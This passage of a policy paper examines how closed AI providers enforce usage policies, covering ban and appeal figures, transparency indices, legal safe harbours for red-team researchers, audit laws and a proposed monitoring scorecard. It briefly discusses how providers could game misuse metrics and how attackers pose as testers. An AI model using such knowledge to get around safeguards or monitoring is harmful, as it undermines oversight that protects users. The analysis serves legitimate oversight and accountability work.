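Anthropic (2026) also reports a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 on its Transparency Hub. The table compares this total with those for two earlier periods, taken from the February and August 2025 editions.

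| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its January 2026 edition, so the number rose almost eightfold in the following six months. The rise could reflect more misuse, better detection, more customers, or a few resellers opening accounts in bulk. Anthropic may also be counting more kinds of ban. The 2025 editions mention only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 editions add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. The hub does not break the bans down by reason, so the total may include both people banned for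 living in an unsupported country and people banned for writing malware.

The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. If everyone who did not appeal deserved the ban, about 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, or 0.4%. If those who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the number would be

11.4 million × (42,000 ÷ 398,000) ≈ 1.2 million

The true figure is probably closer to the lower one, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. But some of them will have given up or opened another account instead, and Anthropic's reviewers may have rejected some valid appeals.

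| Question | Anthropic's case reports | Transparency Hub |
|---|---|---|
| How many accounts did it ban? | Given for some operations | 11.4 million in six months |
| How many users appealed? | Not given | 398,000 |
| How many bans were wrong? | Not given | 42,000 overturned |
| How long did detection take? | Rarely given | Not given |
| How many banned users returned? | A few examples | Not given |
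| How much misuse did it miss? | A few examples | Not given |

Anthropic's figures on child abuse material are more informative because they show how many reports each detection method produced. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. A similar breakdown of bans would show how many began with automated detection and how many with a tip.

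European law already requires some reporting on moderation, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of the Claude.ai website that fall under the Act. Anthropic adds that the official templates do not always suit a service like Claude.

Other companies leave similar gaps. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed 13 providers and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The leading companies had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the others limited progress. Providers report child abuse material, but the public does not know how common other kinds of misuse are. Partnership on AI also warns that companies increasingly share such information in private. This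 may help a regulator or a competitor, but it leaves out customers and independent researchers.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The best-known comparison of what AI companies disclose is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough.

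Five indicators cover the usage policy: who may use the model, what they may do with it, how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ between regions. Another seven cover monitoring after release, including whether the company discloses misuse incidents and pays outsiders who find flaws. The 2025 edition replaced earlier indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, so a company no longer loses a point for saying nothing about appeals.

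The averages for open and closed developers below are calculated from the published company scores.

| Subject | 5 open-weight developers | 8 closed developers | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and enforcement | 64% | 73% | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 45% | 43% |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that open-weight developers did better than closed developers overall and in each of the three broad areas it covers. Closed developers were ahead on these two subjects, where they should have an advantage because they can watch their customers, but the lead is too small to mean much. Without IBM, which scored 100% on monitoring, the open-weight average would fall from 40% to 25%. Four companies scored zero on monitoring, two open (Alibaba and DeepSeek) and two closed (Midjourney and xAI).

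Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points on its usage policy, while OpenAI earned three. The points are for disclosure, so a company that publishes its number of bans gets the same credit whether it catches most misuse or hardly any. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well the safeguards trained into their models work. None of the 13 companies released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests.

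The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this does not prove that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter. They did find some cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had previously published.

### When testing breaks the rules

Outsiders could test the safeguards themselves, but checking whether a model will write malware means asking it for malware, which usually breaks the usage policy. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Klyman cites the group's finding that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers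 from its rules.

Some researchers responded by choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing their results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues learned this partly from informal discussions with one another and with peers, so their evidence does not show how common the problem was. But a researcher who needs the same user account for other work has reason not to risk losing it.

Closed models are also harder to test. When a request fails, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model declined it, a filter blocked it or the application cut off the answer. Someone who has the weights can at least test the model by itself.

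Longpre and colleagues asked companies to protect researchers with a safe harbour that has a legal part and a technical part. The legal part is a promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. They adapted their definition of good faith from the US Justice Department's, under which researchers must try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve safety. The technical part protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

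Criminals could claim the same protection. Members of the espionage group GTG-1002 posed as security testers, and they would probably have posed as safety researchers if that had kept the group's accounts open. Requiring university approval would stop most such claims, because the university would have a record of the project from before the testing began. It would not stop a genuine researcher from misusing the access, and it might exclude capable people without an institutional affiliation.

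Protection from suspension also makes it harder to test the provider's monitoring. If staff know which accounts belong to researchers and leave those accounts alone, nobody finds out whether the monitoring would have caught them. The university could instead keep the list of research accounts to itself. The provider would ban any account it caught, and the university would confirm which ones were tests so that the provider could restore them.

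Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI published detailed terms for rewarding people who report flaws in its AI, whereas Anthropic left out key terms. Five companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed that they give outside researchers free use of their APIs. Free use lowers the cost of testing but does not protect researchers from a ban. A company can also favour researchers it likes when it hands out credits, a complaint Longpre and colleagues made about the access programmes of 2024.

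### What the law requires

Most of the new laws on advanced AI require developers to publish a plan for managing risk and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires a regular outside check.

| Law | Applies from | What developers must disclose | Annual independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026 | Usage policy, to the regulator and to businesses that build on the model | No |
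| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |

The EU AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies but, as Klyman notes, does not require them to enforce those policies. Companies can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which encourages them to consider publishing their safety documents but does not require it. When Wan and colleagues wrote their paper, seven of the 13 companies they studied had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. They conclude that the Act requires little public disclosure from these companies. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write the code.

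China goes further on enforcement. Its 2023 rules require providers to act against illegal use, for example by warning users, limiting what they can do or suspending them. But Chinese guidance lists subverting state power among the uses developers should prevent, so a legal duty to enforce can also serve political censorship.

The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, closely follows the other two states' laws. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the law protects employees who report safety concerns and gives them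 a confidential way to do so. These protections could matter a great deal for monitoring, since employees are often the only people who know that a control has failed.

These laws mainly cover catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely tracks California's definitions. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, far fewer than 50. A provider could also miss most of the romance fraud on its service and have nothing to report.

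The audit in Illinois is an advance. Earlier laws rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But the audit checks whether the developer complies with the Act, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor its most capable model for attempts to make biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that the monitoring software is running and that staff review its alarms, and so find the company compliant, without measuring how many attempts the software misses.

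Developers also hire their own auditors. Longpre and colleagues cite research on the conflicts of interest that arise when companies choose who examines them, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Even so, an auditor with access to internal records should learn more than someone who can read only what the company publishes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have voluntarily promised outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board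 committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

An evaluator inside the company could check things that an outsider never sees, such as how long a flagged account stays open. How much the public learns would depend on whether the evaluator can publish bad results without the company's permission, and whether the company can end the arrangement because of those results. Amodei made the proposal as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development. An evaluator appointed for that purpose might study only the next model's abilities and not look at the accounts that misuse the current one.

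### A scorecard for closed providers

Auditors and embedded evaluators would be more useful if they measured the same things at every company. Six measurements would cover most of what closed release is supposed to achieve.

| Measure | Evidence an auditor would need | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic covered by monitoring | Request counts for every contract and cloud route | Count accounts instead of requests |
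| Detection rate on planted tests | Results from test accounts that the auditor designed and kept secret from monitoring staff | Use easy tests or warn the staff |
| False-positive rate | Blind review of a random sample of flags, plus the number of legitimate accounts checked | Count only the bans overturned on appeal |
| Median time to action | Times of the first misuse, the first flag and the provider's response | Close many trivial accounts quickly |
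| Return rate after bans | Attempts by testers to return, plus the provider's records linking accounts | Avoid looking for people who return |
| Results of fine-tuning audits | Outcomes for planted harmful and harmless training jobs | Use only attacks that the checks already catch |

The first measure can mislead even when the provider reports it honestly. For example, a provider might have a million individual customers who each send 100 requests a month, and 50 businesses with zero data retention that each send 4 million. If it keeps records only for the individuals, its monitoring covers more than 99.9% of accounts but only a third of requests. The provider should report the share of requests it monitors, and separate the traffic it can review later from the traffic it only filters as it arrives.

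A provider can easily improve its median time to action without catching serious misuse any sooner. If it closes 900 spam accounts within an hour and 100 espionage accounts after 60 days, its median is an hour or less. It should therefore report each kind of misuse separately. It should also include the cases it missed, which is possible only with planted test accounts. If it finds 90 of 200 test accounts during a 30-day trial, more than half were still active at the end, so it should report the median as "more than 30 days".

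The return rate has a similar weakness, because it counts only the returns a company detects. Until the police named the Tumbler Ridge shooter, OpenAI would have counted her as a banned user who stayed away. A company that made no effort to link accounts could report a return rate of zero. An auditor could instead have testers try to open new accounts after a ban, using methods seen in real cases, and record how long each account lasts.

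A provider should report its worst fine-tuning result as well as its average, because an average like the 56.2% for Egler and colleagues' auditing agent can hide attacks that usually succeed. Auditors should also add new attacks each year. A provider that offers no fine-tuning could say so.

Companies may object that publishing these figures would help criminals find where the monitoring is weakest. That is a fair concern about a detailed breakdown by method, but much less so about an overall rate for each broad kind of misuse. The auditor could see the full results while the public sees only the broader figures. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index already disclose how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

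Privacy is a bigger problem for some measures than for others. Planted tests use invented conversations, so the auditor can measure detection and response times without reading anything a real customer wrote. Measuring the false-positive rate requires looking at real accounts, including those of people who did nothing wrong, though a small random sample would limit the intrusion. Where the customer holds the records, as in the systems OpenAI and Anthropic have designed for businesses, the auditor would also need that customer's consent.
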